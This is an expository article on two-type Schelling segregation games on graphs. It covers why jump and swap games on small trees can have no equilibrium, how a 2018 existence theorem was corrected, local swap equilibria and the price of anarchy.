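# Two-type Schelling games on graphs: why equilibria can fail to exist, and what follows for variant models

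## What is a two-type Schelling game on a graph?

A two-type Schelling game models how two groups sort themselves over a set of places when each member prefers neighbours of her own group. The places are the nodes of a graph, which is a network of points joined by lines. Red and blue agents occupy the nodes, at most one to a node, and an agent moves whenever another node would give her a larger share of neighbours of her own colour. A placement is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by moving. Some of these games have no equilibrium, even on trees of ten or eleven nodes.

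### From Schelling's checkerboard to strategic agents

The model comes from experiments that the economist Thomas Schelling did by hand. In *Models of Segregation* (1969), he laid out 35 plusses and 35 zeros in random order along a line. Each stood for a person who was content if at least half of their eight nearest neighbours were of the same kind. Twenty-four of the seventy were discontented. They moved in turn, each to the nearest point where they would be content, and after two rounds everybody was content. The line then consisted of six blocks of about twelve people, each block all of one kind. On average, neighbours of a person's own kind outnumbered the others by more than five to one, although nobody required more than half.

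Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, repeated the exercise on a board of 13 by 16 squares, about a third of them vacant. Later authors call the share of like neighbours that an agent demands the tolerance threshold, written τ. At a threshold of one-half, segregation was striking, with like neighbours outnumbering unlike ones by at least four to one. At about one-third it was slight, and the ratio stayed below 1.5 to one. Schelling found that segregation rose steeply as the threshold went from 35% to 50%, so the usual summary, that even tolerant people segregate, is truest of people who are only just tolerant. Schelling started from a random layout but moved discontented agents to the nearest satisfactory spot, whereas later accounts tend to have them relocate at random.

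Schelling expected this process to come to rest because, when someone moves towards her own colour, people of that colour near her new square become more likely to stay and people of the other colour become more likely to leave. On the board it usually did come to rest, although Schelling warned that nothing guaranteed everyone a suitable square.

Agents of this kind look for a place that is good enough, and in the random versions they hardly choose at all. In *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents*, Chauhan, Lenzner and Molitor (2018) turned the choice of location into a game. Each agent first tries to reduce the shortfall between its share of like neighbours and τ, and a share above τ is no better than τ itself. An agent may also have a favourite node and want to be near it, but it will accept any distance from that node to reduce the shortfall. Chauhan and colleagues also stated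 that a stable placement always exists when agents have no favourite nodes, but later work refuted this.

Two-tier preferences like these are hard to analyse except on very regular graphs, so *Schelling Games on Graphs* (Elkind, Gan and colleagues, 2019) simplified them. It dropped the threshold, so an agent wants a larger share of like neighbours until all her neighbours are of her type (τ = 1 in the older notation). It also replaced favourite nodes with a division between strategic agents, who move to gain utility, and stubborn agents, who stay at a fixed node whatever surrounds them. Stubborn agents represent people such as older residents, or owners who owe more on a house than it is worth. The paper covers moves to empty nodes. *Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs* (Agarwal, Elkind and colleagues, 2019) used the same preferences for exchanges of places. A 2021 journal article,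 also called *Schelling Games on Graphs* (Agarwal, Elkind and colleagues), combined the two papers. The article defines the classical game, which is the baseline for all later variants.

### The rules of the classical game

The graph, or topology, is undirected: if one node neighbours another, the reverse is true as well. An agent's friends are all the other agents of her type, wherever they are. Suppose that *f* friends and *e* agents of the other type occupy the nodes next to hers. Her utility is

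*u* = *f* / (*f* + *e*),

and *u* = 0 if she has no neighbours. The agent herself does not count, and neither do empty nodes. By the zero convention, an agent who lives alone is exactly as badly off as one whose neighbours are all of the other colour. It also follows that a leaf, a node with a single neighbour, can only ever give a utility of 0 or 1. Leaves are all-or-nothing places, which makes them attractive to an agent who already has a mixed neighbourhood and can find a leaf beside a friend.

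In a jump game, at least one node is empty. A strategic agent may move alone to any empty node, however far away, but does so only if her utility strictly rises. In a swap game, agents fill every node, and two strategic agents exchange places if both strictly gain. They must be of different colours, because two agents of the same colour would only exchange utilities, so they could not both gain. An equilibrium is a placement with no profitable jump in a jump game, or no profitable swap in a swap game.

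An eleven-node tree devised by Elkind and colleagues illustrates a jump. Its root *a* has one child, *b*. Below *b* are three hubs, *c1*, *c2* and *c3*, each with two leaves. Five red and five blue agents live on the tree. Red agents occupy *a*, *b*, *c1* and both leaves of *c1*. Blue agents occupy *c3*, both leaves of *c3*, *c2* and one leaf of *c2*. The other leaf of *c2* is empty.

The blue agent on *c3* has a red neighbour above her and two blue ones below, so her utility is 2/3. She jumps to the empty leaf, where her only neighbour is the blue agent on *c2* and her utility is 1. No other agent can gain by jumping. The red agent on *b* has two friends among her four neighbours, but at the leaf her only neighbour would be blue. The blue agent on *c2* has a utility of 1/2, but if she moved to the leaf, the only node next to her would be the one she had just emptied, and her utility would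 be 0. The jump from *c3* leaves the two blue agents on its leaves with no neighbours, so their utility drops from 1 to 0. Schelling expected agents to settle because of the friends a mover joins, but here the harm to the friends she leaves keeps the agents from settling.

The ten-node tree of Agarwal and colleagues gives an example of a swap. Its root has three children, each with two leaves, and five agents of each colour again fill all the nodes. Red agents occupy the root, the first child and both its leaves, and the second child. Blue agents occupy the other nodes. The red agent at the root has utility 2/3, because two of its three neighbours are red. A blue agent on a leaf of the second child has utility 0, because its only neighbour is red. These two agents swap because both gain. The red agent's utility rises to 1, and the blue agent's rises to 1/3 because the third child of the root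 is blue.

### Existence, potential functions and weak acyclicity

A claim that a game "settles down" can mean several things, and confusing them makes results on Schelling games easy to misread. Each placement can be drawn as a dot, with an arrow from one dot to another wherever a single profitable move turns the first placement into the second. An equilibrium is a dot with no outgoing arrows. The number of dots is finite. On the eleven-node tree there are 2,772 if agents of the same colour are interchangeable, since there are eleven choices for the empty node and, for each, 252 ways to colour the other ten.

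The weakest claim is that an equilibrium exists, meaning a placement from which no agent has a profitable move. Play may still never reach one. A game is weakly acyclic if from every placement some sequence of profitable moves leads to an equilibrium, though other sequences may not. If each move is chosen at random from the available profitable moves, play in a weakly acyclic game reaches an equilibrium with probability one. A much stronger property is that every sequence of profitable moves ends, no matter which agents move or in what order.

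A potential function is the standard tool for proving that strongest property. It assigns a number to each placement so that every profitable move changes the number in the same direction. A natural candidate in a Schelling game is the number of neighbouring pairs of different colours, since agents move to be near their own colour. This number falls with each profitable move on some graphs, but it stays at three in the swap on the ten-node tree.

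Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, sets out how these properties are related, in a theorem that goes back to Monderer and Shapley in 1996 and Kukushkin in 2004. In a finite game, a potential function exists exactly when every run of profitable moves ends. One direction is immediate, because a number that rises at every step can never return to an earlier value. For the other, suppose that no run goes on for ever, and give each placement the length of the longest run that starts there, with a minus sign in front. Any profitable move leaves a shorter longest run ahead, so the number rises. Milchtaich states the theorem for moves by single players, but the argument uses only the dots and arrows, and so it holds for swaps as well. The whole order is:

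a potential function exists ⇔ every run ends ⇒ the game is weakly acyclic ⇒ an equilibrium exists

Neither of the one-way implications holds in reverse. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) gives a small game that is weakly acyclic but has no potential function. Two players play matching pennies, in which one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Either player can also leave for a payoff of −0.5, and a player left behind gets −1. The loser always gains by turning her coin over, so the players can keep turning coins forever. But the loser also gains by leaving, after which the other player gains by leaving too, and then neither gains by returning.

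Suppose we change only one payoff, so that a player who leaves alone gets −2. Both players being out is still an equilibrium, since a player who came back alone would drop from −0.5 to −1. But when both are at the table, the loser has no reason to leave first, so the players keep turning their coins over forever. The altered game therefore has an equilibrium but is not weakly acyclic. More generally, *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (2011) points out that any game that is not weakly acyclic has at least one starting point from which play must oscillate forever.

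An improving cycle, a sequence of profitable moves that returns to an earlier placement, therefore rules out a potential function but not an equilibrium. Chauhan and colleagues found six-step improving cycles on a grid, in jump games where all agents share a favourite node and the threshold lies between one-third and two-thirds. Those cycles leave open whether the games have equilibria. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026) covers a close relative of the Schelling game in which agents jump between coalitions. For some of the paper's cost functions, including one that uses averages, improving cycles exist and yet every instance has an equilibrium.

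If a game has no equilibrium, every placement has an improving move. Since there are finitely many placements, every run eventually revisits one. The game therefore has improving cycles, has no potential function and is not weakly acyclic. Proving that no equilibrium exists requires ruling out every placement, which a simulation that never stops does not do.

### Why the equilibria are pure

Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player picks among her options at random with chosen probabilities. It does not guarantee a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, as *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (2019) notes. For example, matching pennies without the option to leave has no pure equilibrium, but it has a mixed one in which both players toss their coins.

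Nash's theorem does not apply to Schelling games as they are defined. It requires a payoff for every combination of choices, but some combinations are impossible here because two agents may not share a node. Agents who randomise independently will sometimes produce such a combination. For example, two agents who each toss a coin to choose between the same two nodes will collide half the time, and the model assigns no utility to a collision. If we add a rule for collisions, such as giving both agents a utility of 0 or holding a lottery for the node, a jump game becomes an ordinary finite game and Nash's theorem applies. However, the equilibrium then depends partly on the added rule, which is not in the original model.

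Game theorists study games in which one player's choice limits what the others may choose. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) covers finite games of this kind. It mentions the objection that players might pick an impossible combination, but sets it aside.

Swap games are even further from Nash's setting. Nash's theorem concerns players who deviate one at a time, but an agent in a swap game can move only by trading places with a partner who also gains. A collision rule would not change that. Both kinds of game are meant to explain lasting patterns of residence in which each agent has one address, and a pure equilibrium is such a pattern.

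## Why can a jump game have no equilibrium?

The eleven-node tree with five red and five blue agents has no stable placement. This contradicts a theorem that Chauhan and colleagues published in 2018, which for about a year seemed to rule out such cases. According to the theorem, a jump game always has a stable placement when no agent has a favourite node. The theorem covers every connected graph and every threshold, including the classical threshold of 1. Its proof gives a procedure for constructing the placement, but the procedure fails on this tree.

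### The 2018 recipe

The recipe keeps the two colours as far apart as possible. It starts with two nodes at the greatest distance in the graph and places the first red agent on one of them. It then adds the other red agents one at a time, each on the free node with the highest score. A node's score is the fraction of its neighbouring nodes, including empty ones, that hold red agents. After placing all the red agents, it adds the blue agents in the same way, starting from the other node.

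On the eleven-node tree, the greatest distance is four steps, between leaves of different hubs. Suppose the first red agent takes a leaf of *c1*. The only node with a red neighbour is then *c1*, which scores 1/3, so the second red agent goes there. The other leaf of *c1* now scores 1, because its single neighbour is red, while *b* scores 1/4. The third red agent takes the leaf and the fourth takes *b*. Then *a* scores 1 and the hubs *c2* and *c3* score 1/3 each, so the fifth red agent goes to *a*.

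The first blue agent takes a leaf of *c3*, the second takes *c3* and the third takes the other leaf of *c3*. Only *c2* and its two leaves are still free, and the fourth blue agent would score 0 on any of them, since none has a blue neighbour yet. However we break this tie, the fourth and fifth agents end up on *c2* and one of its leaves.

The result is the placement from the previous section's example of a jump, with one leaf of *c2* empty. It is the reference placement from here on.

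The recipe looks for an agent's best node only when she is placed, and never checks whether later arrivals have made a free node more attractive to her. Chauhan and colleagues overlooked this when they reasoned that every agent in such a placement is either content or already has the highest share of like neighbours she can get, so nobody wants to move. When the second blue agent settled on *c3*, *c2* was empty, and a leaf of *c2* would have given her a utility of 0. Two more blue agents then settled on *c2* and one of its leaves. The leaf that is still free now has a blue neighbour and offers her a utility of 1, whereas she has 2/3 on *c3*.

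### Four jumps and back again

The agent on *c3* therefore jumps, and three more jumps restore the original pattern of colours.

| Jump | Who moves, and where | Her utility | Other blue agents whose utility changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent on *c3*, to the empty leaf of *c2* | 2/3 → 1 | Both agents on leaves of *c3*: 1 → 0; the agent on *c2*: 1/2 → 2/3 |
| 2 | An agent on a leaf of *c3*, to *c3* | 0 → 1/2 | The agent on the other leaf of *c3*: 0 → 1 |
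| 3 | The agent on *c2*, to the empty leaf of *c3* | 2/3 → 1 | Both agents on leaves of *c2*: 1 → 0; the agent on *c3*: 1/2 → 2/3 |
| 4 | An agent on a leaf of *c2*, to *c2* | 0 → 1/2 | The agent on the other leaf of *c2*: 0 → 1 |

After the first jump, the two agents below *c3* have no neighbours. One of them moves up to *c3*, where her neighbours are the red agent on *b* and the blue agent on the other leaf. The leaf she left is empty and does not count, so her utility is 1/2. Now *c2* has two blue agents below it and *c3* has one, which is the reference placement with *c2* and *c3* exchanged. The third and fourth jumps therefore repeat the first and second with the sides swapped.

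If the agent who fills *c2* in the fourth jump is the one who started on *c3*, the same leaf is empty as at the beginning. The colours are then back where they started, although three blue agents have changed places among themselves. Three such rounds, or twelve jumps, return every agent to her starting node.

No other jump is profitable at any step. When *c3* is empty, for example, the red agent on *b* has a utility of 2/3 and would get 0 on *c3*. The other red agents already have 1. The blue agent on *c2* has 2/3 and would get the same on *c3*. Only the two agents below *c3* can gain, and it does not matter which of them moves. Play that starts from the reference placement therefore never leaves a set of six colour patterns. In four of them the empty node is a leaf of *c2* or *c3*, and in the other two it is *c2* or *c3* itself.

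The loop also shows why counting neighbouring pairs cannot give a potential function. The reference placement has seven pairs of neighbours of the same colour and two pairs of different colours. The first jump reduces these numbers to six and one, and the second jump brings them back to seven and two. In the first jump, the agent gives up two friends and one neighbour of the other colour for a single friend, so her share of friends rises although she has fewer of them. An agent who cared only about her number of friends, or who was content with a share of two-thirds, would have stayed on *c3*. Total utility also fails as a potential function. It falls from 8 2/3 to 7 1/3 with the first jump, because the agent who leaves *c3* gains 1/3 while the two below her lose 1 each, and it returns to 8 2/3 with the second.

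### Why no other placement is stable

The loop proves that the game has no potential function and is not weakly acyclic. But six patterns are a small part of the 2,772 that the tree allows, so a stable placement could still exist out of reach from the reference placement. Elkind and colleagues ruled this out in 2019 by checking the four kinds of position the empty node can have: *a*, *b*, a hub or a leaf below a hub. We call a hub and its two leaves a branch. Each colour has five agents, so the argument is the same if we swap the colours, and we can choose the colour of one agent freely in each case.

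Suppose that *a* is empty and that the agent on *b* is red. The other four red agents live in the three branches, which are all full. Each branch has three nodes, and four is not a multiple of three, so at least one branch contains both colours. If its hub is red, one of its leaves is blue, and the agent on the hub has a utility below 1. If its hub is blue, a red agent lives on one of its leaves and has a utility of 0. In either case, a red agent can improve by jumping to *a*, where her only neighbour is the red agent on *b* and her utility is 1.

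Now suppose that *b* is empty and that the agent on *a* is red. She has no neighbours and a utility of 0. On *b* her neighbours would be the agents on the three hubs, so if any of them is red she can raise her utility to at least 1/3. If all three hubs are blue, she has no reason to move, but the other four red agents do. They all live on leaves below blue hubs, where their utility is 0. Any of them could raise her utility to 1/4 by jumping to *b*, where she would have one red neighbour, on *a*, and three blue ones.

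If a hub is empty, the agents on its two leaves have no neighbours, so both have a utility of 0. If they are the same colour, either can move to the hub and have the other as a friend. Her only other neighbour there would be the agent on *b*, so her utility would be at least 1/2. If they are different colours, one of them matches the colour of the agent on *b*. She can move to the hub and get exactly 1/2, with a friend on *b* and an agent of the other colour on the leaf.

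In the remaining 1,512 of the 2,772 patterns, a leaf is empty. Let *c* be the hub above the empty leaf, and suppose that the agent on *c* is red. Any other red agent would have a utility of 1 on that leaf, so we only need to find one with at least one blue neighbour. Elkind and colleagues call such an agent hungry.

- If the agent on *b* is red, she is hungry unless all her neighbours are red. In that event *a*, *b* and the three hubs account for all five red agents, and every agent on a leaf below a hub is blue. The agents on the two hubs other than *c* then have one red neighbour and two blue ones each, so both are hungry.
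- If the agent on *b* is blue, any red agent on *a* or on one of the other two hubs is hungry, because she lives next to *b*. If there are no red agents on those three nodes, the four red agents we have not yet located are all on leaves below hubs. At most one of them can be below *c*, where one leaf is empty. The other three or four live below blue hubs, have a utility of 0 and are hungry.

Every placement thus gives some agent a profitable jump, and the game has no equilibrium.

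In their 2021 journal article, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that when a leaf is empty and the agent on *b* has the same colour as the agent on the hub above it, the agent on *b* is hungry. This is false when that colour fills *a*, *b* and all three hubs, since the agent on *b* then has only friends around her. There are twelve such patterns, one for each choice of colour and empty leaf. The 2019 conference paper correctly states that either the agent on *b* is hungry or the agents on the other hubs are. The theorem still holds, because those twelve patterns also contain a hungry agent.

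A placement that looks well separated can still be unstable. In one example, *b* is empty, which splits the tree into *a* and three separate branches. Red agents fill the branch of *c1*, and blue agents fill the branch of *c3*. A fourth red agent is on *a*, and the fifth is on a leaf of *c2*, with blue agents on *c2* and its other leaf. The agent on *a* has no neighbouring agents, so she jumps to *b*, where one of her three neighbours is red. Now *a* is empty and next to a red agent. The red agent below *c2*, whose only neighbour is blue, jumps to *a* and raises her utility from 0 to 1. This produces the reference placement, from which the four jumps follow.

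### More than two colours

Elkind and colleagues proved the theorem for every number of types *k* ≥ 2. Their construction has 2*k* + 1 agents of each type, so *k*(2*k* + 1) agents in all, and the tree has one more node than that. The root again has one child, but the child now has 2*k* − 1 hubs below it, each with *k* leaves. Setting *k* = 2 gives the eleven-node tree. With three types, there are 21 agents on 22 nodes, and the tree has five hubs with three leaves each.

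The proof goes through the same four positions, and the numbers in the construction fit what each of them requires:

- **An empty root.** Apart from the agent on *b*, there are 2*k* agents of her type. A branch has *k* + 1 nodes, so 2*k* agents are too many for one branch and too few for two. Some branch must be mixed.
- **An empty *b*.** If no hub has an agent of the same type as the agent on the root, the other 2*k* agents of that type are on leaves below strangers. One of them can jump to *b* and have a single friend among 2*k* neighbours.
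- **An empty hub.** There are *k* agents below it. Either two of them share a type, or all *k* types are present and one agent matches the agent on *b*. In both situations someone can move up and get at least 1/*k*.
- **An empty leaf.** The root, *b* and the hubs add up to 2*k* + 1 nodes. If agents of one type fill all of them, none of that type are left for the leaves, and the agents on the hubs have strangers below them.

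### What the counterexample depends on

The theorem does not require stubborn agents, who never leave their nodes. Stubborn agents make it much easier to build a game without an equilibrium, because one can surround an empty node with them and so control the utility it offers. On the eleven-node tree, every agent is free to move, and their moves keep changing the utility of the empty node. Kreisel, Boehmer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Equilibria in Schelling Games* that deciding whether a given game has an equilibrium is still NP-hard when all agents are strategic.

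The theorem does not need a graph with cycles either. A tree has only one route between any two nodes, so the repeating sequence of jumps does not come from agents travelling round a ring in the graph. Agents can jump to an empty node at any distance, and the graph matters only because it determines who is next to whom. Nor does the graph need many connections. In the eleven-node tree, *b* has four neighbours, the hubs have three each, and all other nodes have one.

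A jump game can also have no equilibrium when it has only one empty node, the fewest a jump game can have. Each agent then decides only whether to move to that node or stay.

Whether this tree has an equilibrium depends on how many agents there are of each colour. With four red and six blue agents, an equilibrium exists. Red agents occupy *b* and the whole branch of *c1*, blue agents fill the other two branches, and *a* is empty. The three red agents in the branch of *c1* already have a utility of 1, so they cannot gain by moving. The red agent on *b* has a utility of 1/3 and would be alone on *a*. A blue agent who moved to *a* would have only a red neighbour, so no blue agent gains by moving either. With five agents of each colour this arrangement is impossible, because one red agent is left over after *b* and a whole branch are full.

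Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on which neighbours the agents prefer. *Diversity-seeking Jump Games in Networks* (2023) proves that if agents prefer neighbours of other types, an equilibrium always exists on a tree with one empty node and no stubborn agents.

### The correction

The 2018 theorem and the eleven-node tree contradict each other, since the theorem covers a threshold of 1 and any connected graph. When Elkind and colleagues published the tree in 2019, they described the earlier paper's convergence results but did not mention the conflict. That same year Lenzner and Molitor, two of the 2018 paper's three authors, took up the new result with six others in *Convergence and Hardness of Strategic Schelling Segregation* (Echzell, Friedrich and colleagues, 2019). They reported that a stable placement can fail to exist on a tree at a threshold of 1, and conjectured that equilibria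 are not guaranteed in any of the settings for which they had found improving cycles. This nearly reversed the 2018 paper's closing conjecture that stable placements exist in all its variants.

In a footnote to their 2021 journal article, Agarwal and colleagues explicitly stated that their results correct the existence theorem in the 2018 paper. The footnote covers both swap games and jump games because the 2018 theorem used a similar approach for both.

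Chauhan and colleagues' 2018 conjecture that jump games without favourite nodes have a potential function, the second conjecture from that year, is also false. The four-jump loop rules out a potential function at a threshold of 1. Echzell and colleagues ruled one out for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, using a graph with a loop in which each step has exactly one profitable jump. The 2018 result that jumps always end on a ring still holds, because its proof uses a potential function made for rings rather than the recipe.

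## Does swapping places instead of jumping restore equilibria?

Some swap games still have no equilibrium, even on a tree with ten nodes. If only agents on adjacent nodes may swap, every game on a tree has an equilibrium, but many of the placements this restriction makes stable are very bad for the agents.

### What changes when every node is full

On the eleven-node tree, the agent who jumped away from *c3* left two friends with no neighbours and left an empty node that others could move to. Neither can happen in a swap game on a connected graph, because every node is always occupied. An agent who wants to move must also find a partner of the other colour who would gain from the swap, and this requirement might block many moves.

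With two types, it blocks very few. Bilò, Bilò and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Influence and Locality in Swap Schelling Games*, derived a simple test for when two agents swap. Suppose that a red agent has utility *p*, a blue agent has utility *q*, and they are not neighbours. A share 1 − *q* of the blue agent's neighbours are red, so this is the utility the red agent would get in her place. The blue agent would get 1 − *p* in return. Each of them gains

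1 − *p* − *q*,

so either both want to swap or neither does. They swap exactly when their utilities add up to less than 1.

If the two agents are neighbours, they remain neighbours after swapping, so each has one fewer neighbour who could be a friend. Both then gain only if *p* + *q* < 1 − 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of neighbours at whichever of the two nodes has fewer. If one of them lives on a leaf, *d* is 1 and the condition cannot hold, so an agent on a leaf never swaps with her only neighbour.

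### No placement on the ten-node tree is stable

Agarwal and colleagues proved in Theorem 3.5 of their 2021 article that five red and five blue agents on the ten-node tree have no swap equilibrium. The root has three children, the hubs *h1*, *h2* and *h3*, and each hub has two leaves. At least two hubs hold agents of the same colour, so suppose *h1* and *h2* are red. If they are blue, the same argument works with the colours exchanged.

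Suppose that each of these hubs has a blue agent on a leaf below it. The red agent on *h1* has a utility below 1, and the blue agent below *h2* has a utility of 0. They are not neighbours and their utilities add up to less than 1, so they swap. The red agent's only neighbour is now the red agent on *h2*, so its utility is 1. The blue agent gets at least 1/3 on *h1*, because a blue agent is still on a leaf below it.

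A stable placement would therefore need one of the two hubs, say *h1*, to have red agents on both its leaves. The agents on *h1* and *h2* are also red, which makes four red agents and leaves only one more. At least one leaf of *h2* therefore holds a blue agent, whose utility is 0. Whether she can find someone to swap with depends on the root.

If the root is blue, the blue agent with utility 0 swaps with the red agent on *h1*. The red agent starts with two red neighbours and one blue one, so the swap raises her utility from 2/3 to 1. On *h1*, one of the blue agent's three neighbours, the agent at the root, is a friend, so her utility rises from 0 to 1/3.

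If the root is red, the red agents must occupy the root, *h2*, *h1* and both leaves of *h1*, and the blue agents must occupy the other five nodes. The first section's example of a swap starts from this placement. The red agent at the root swaps with a blue agent below *h2*, and the red agent goes from 2/3 to 1 while the blue agent goes from 0 to 1/3. Each gains 1 − 2/3 − 0 = 1/3. This completes the proof, since the root is either red or blue.

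Each of the last two cases leads to the other. When the red agent leaves the root, the agent on *h1* loses a friend and her utility drops from 1 to 2/3. She then swaps with the other blue agent below *h2*. After both swaps, the branch of *h2* is all red and the branch of *h3* is all blue. The root and *h1* are blue, and the leaves of *h1* are red. This is the starting pattern with the colours exchanged and the hubs in different roles.

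Two more swaps of the same kind restore the starting colours, except that every branch's pattern has shifted by one hub. Three rounds of four swaps restore the original pattern exactly. As in the jump game, each move harms friends the mover leaves behind, which gives another agent a reason to move.

The tree has nine pairs of neighbours, and the number that match in colour stays at six throughout this loop. Bilò and colleagues proved that a profitable swap always increases the number of matching pairs if the two nodes differ by at most one in their number of neighbours. This guarantees equilibria on regular and almost regular graphs. If the difference is two, a profitable swap can leave the number of matching pairs unchanged. Nodes on the ten-node tree have either one neighbour or three, so they can differ by two, the smallest difference the guarantee doesn't cover.

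### Three or more types

Agarwal and colleagues extended the theorem to any *k* ≥ 3 types with a larger tree. There are *k*² − 2 agents of each type, and the root is joined to *k*(*k* − 1) − 1 hubs with *k* leaves each. For *k* = 3, this gives 21 agents on a tree with five hubs and three leaves per hub. For *k* = 2, the formula gives a four-node star, which has an equilibrium, so the two-type case needs a different tree.

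With more types, the two agents in a swap no longer gain equally. A neighbour who is not red may be green instead of blue, so one agent may want a swap that the other refuses. The proof therefore has to find swaps that both agents want, and it uses three observations to find them.

The first directly extends the two-type argument. If the agents on two hubs have the same type, and both hubs have a leaf agent of the same second type below them, the agent on one hub swaps with the leaf agent below the other.

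Next, suppose that every type has an agent on some hub, and let *x* be the type of the agent at the root. If a leaf below a hub of type *x* holds an agent of another type, that agent swaps with the root agent. The root agent gets utility 1 on the leaf, and the other agent has a friend on one of the hubs. Otherwise, the hubs of type *x* have only agents of type *x* below them. Those branches are too small to hold every agent of type *x*, so some are on leaves below hubs of other types. Agarwal and colleagues show by counting that if one of them is below a hub of type *y*, another hub must also have type *y*. She swaps with the agent on that other hub, who gets utility 1 on the leaf, while she gains the root agent as a friend.

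In the remaining case, some type has no agent on any hub. All its agents, except perhaps one at the root, are then on leaves. For *k* ≥ 4, they are spread over so many branches that two of those branches must have hubs of the same type, and the first observation applies. With three types, there is one exception, where the missing type has one agent at the root and its other six fill all the leaves below two hubs of different types. An agent on a third hub must then have the same type as one of those two hubs, and she swaps with an agent on a leaf below that hub.

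### Swaps between next-door neighbours

Schelling suggested that people might move only locally, and Bilò and colleagues turned this idea into a rule for swap games. Their reason is that people want to stay close to their work or their children's school. Under the rule, two agents may swap only if an edge joins their nodes and both strictly gain. A placement with no such swap is a local swap equilibrium.

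The last placement in the proof for the ten-node tree is stable under this rule. The profitable swap was between the root and a leaf of *h2*, which are two steps apart, so the rule forbids it. Only three pairs of neighbours have different colours:

- **The root and *h3*.** The red agent has 2/3 at the root and would have three blue neighbours on *h3*. The blue agent has 2/3 on *h3* and would have three red neighbours at the root. Both would drop to 0.
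- ***h2* and either of its leaves.** The red agent has 1/3 on *h2*. On the leaf, her only neighbour would be the blue agent who had taken her place, so she would also drop to 0.

Bilò and colleagues proved that a local swap equilibrium exists on every tree, for any number of types. They construct one by choosing any node as the root and filling the tree from the bottom up, with all the agents of the first type, then all those of the second, and so on. Each node is filled only after all the nodes below it, so no agent has an agent of a later type below it.

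In any pair of neighbours of different types, one agent is directly above the other and has the later type, so none of her friends live below the lower agent. If the two swapped, the upper agent's neighbours would be the lower agent, now above her, and the agents below, none of whom are her friends. Her utility would be 0, so she would refuse. Therefore no local swap is profitable.

The rule allows swaps only between direct neighbours, which is much stricter than the need to live near a school would suggest. On the ten-node tree, an equilibrium also exists if agents may swap over one or two steps. The placement just after the red agent leaves the root is then stable, because the next swap, between *h1* and a leaf of *h2*, covers three steps. If agents may swap over up to three steps, every swap in the proof is allowed and there is again no equilibrium. The theorem for all trees covers only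 swaps between direct neighbours.

### Do local swaps have to end?

The construction shows that a stable placement exists on a tree, but not that agents will reach one by swapping. On the ten-node tree, they always do. Agents on leaves cannot take part in a profitable local swap, so profitable swaps can only occur between the root and a hub. These nodes all have three neighbours, so each such swap increases the number of matching pairs, and the swapping must eventually end.

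For trees in general, the question was still open when Bilò, Bilò and colleagues (2022) published the journal version of *Topological influence and locality in swap schelling games*. They also did not know whether every graph has a local swap equilibrium, or whether local swaps end on every graph. They had found no counterexample to either, and their simulations suggested that both might be true.

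Local swaps end wherever unrestricted swaps end, because every local swap is also an unrestricted swap. This covers regular and almost regular graphs, and grids in which nodes have up to four neighbours. On grids that also count diagonal neighbours, local swaps between two types always end, even though unrestricted swaps can cycle.

Counting matching pairs was not enough to prove this, because some profitable local swaps on such a grid reduce their number. Suppose a red agent in a corner has three blue neighbours, and the blue agent diagonally next to her has five blue neighbours out of eight. If these two swap, the blue agent's utility rises from 5/8 to 2/3 and the red agent's from 0 to 1/4, but together they have four friends instead of five. Bilò and colleagues therefore added a tie-breaker, the number of agents with a utility above 0. They showed that the colours around the corner have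 to change before it can be part of another such swap, and that the swaps needed to change them more than make up for the lost pair.

### What the local rule costs

Every swap equilibrium is also a local swap equilibrium, but the reverse is not true. Forbidding moves can only add stable placements, and the more there are, the less informative the prediction is. Of the 252 colour patterns on the ten-node tree, none is stable with unrestricted swaps, but 174 are stable if only neighbours may swap.

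One of these 174 has the lowest total utility of any placement on the tree. Red agents occupy the root, *h1*, *h2* and both leaves of *h3*, and blue agents occupy *h3* and the leaves of *h1* and *h2*. The agents on *h3* and on all the leaves have a utility of 0. The total is 1 1/3, compared with 7 1/3 for the best placement. A blue agent on a leaf of *h1* and a red agent on a leaf of *h3* could both go from 0 to 1 by swapping, but they are four steps apart.

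The usual measure of this loss is the price of anarchy, which is the highest total utility of any placement divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. For local swaps on this tree, it is 5.5. For unrestricted swaps with equal numbers of red and blue agents, Bilò and colleagues (in the 2022 version) show that it is at most 8/3 on any graph that has an equilibrium, and at most slightly above 2 in large games. Because no two agents can both gain by swapping in an equilibrium, any red and blue agents who are not neighbours have utilities that add up to at least 1. Pairing off the agents therefore gives an average utility close to one-half or higher. Under local swaps, the utilities of red and blue agents who are not neighbours can add up to less than 1.

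In the 2020 version, Bilò and colleagues used two stars that share a leaf to show how large the loss can become. Suppose there are 20 agents, ten of each colour. One star has a red agent at its centre and blue agents on its eight unshared leaves. The other has a blue agent at its centre and red agents on its nine unshared leaves. The agent on the shared leaf is blue. No two neighbours want to swap. Only the blue agents on the shared leaf and at the second centre have neighbours of their own colour, with utilities of 1/2 and 1/10, so the total is 0.6. If each star had its own colour, with the shared leaf going to the smaller star, the total would be 19.4, about 32 times as much. For large games of this kind with *n* agents, the ratio grows roughly as 2*n*.

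These losses depend on the graph having leaves. If every node has at least two neighbours, Bilò and colleagues bound the price of anarchy using only the largest and smallest number of neighbours a node has. On large grids with up to four neighbours per node, the price of anarchy is about 5/2 for local swaps, compared with 2 for unrestricted ones. They conclude that the local rule makes equilibria only slightly worse. That is true of grids, but unrestricted swaps already lead to an equilibrium there. The local rule is needed on trees, which include the two joined stars.

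## On which graphs is an equilibrium guaranteed?

Some trees have no equilibrium when agents may move anywhere, but many other graphs have one however many agents there are of each colour. For swaps, the guarantees cover graphs whose nodes all have similar degrees, and some trees. The degree of a node is the number of nodes next to it, occupied or not. For jumps, the guarantees cover little beyond stars, paths and rings.

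### Stars, paths and rings

In a star, every node except the centre is a leaf joined only to the centre. Suppose a red agent is at the centre. On any leaf, a red agent then has utility 1 and a blue agent has utility 0, so nobody gains by moving from one leaf to another. If the agent at the centre jumped to an empty leaf, her only neighbouring node would be the empty centre, and if she swapped with a blue agent, that agent would be her only neighbour. Her utility would be 0 in both cases, so she stays. Every placement with an agent at the centre is therefore an equilibrium for both jumps and swaps. A jump game that starts with the centre empty ends after at most one jump.

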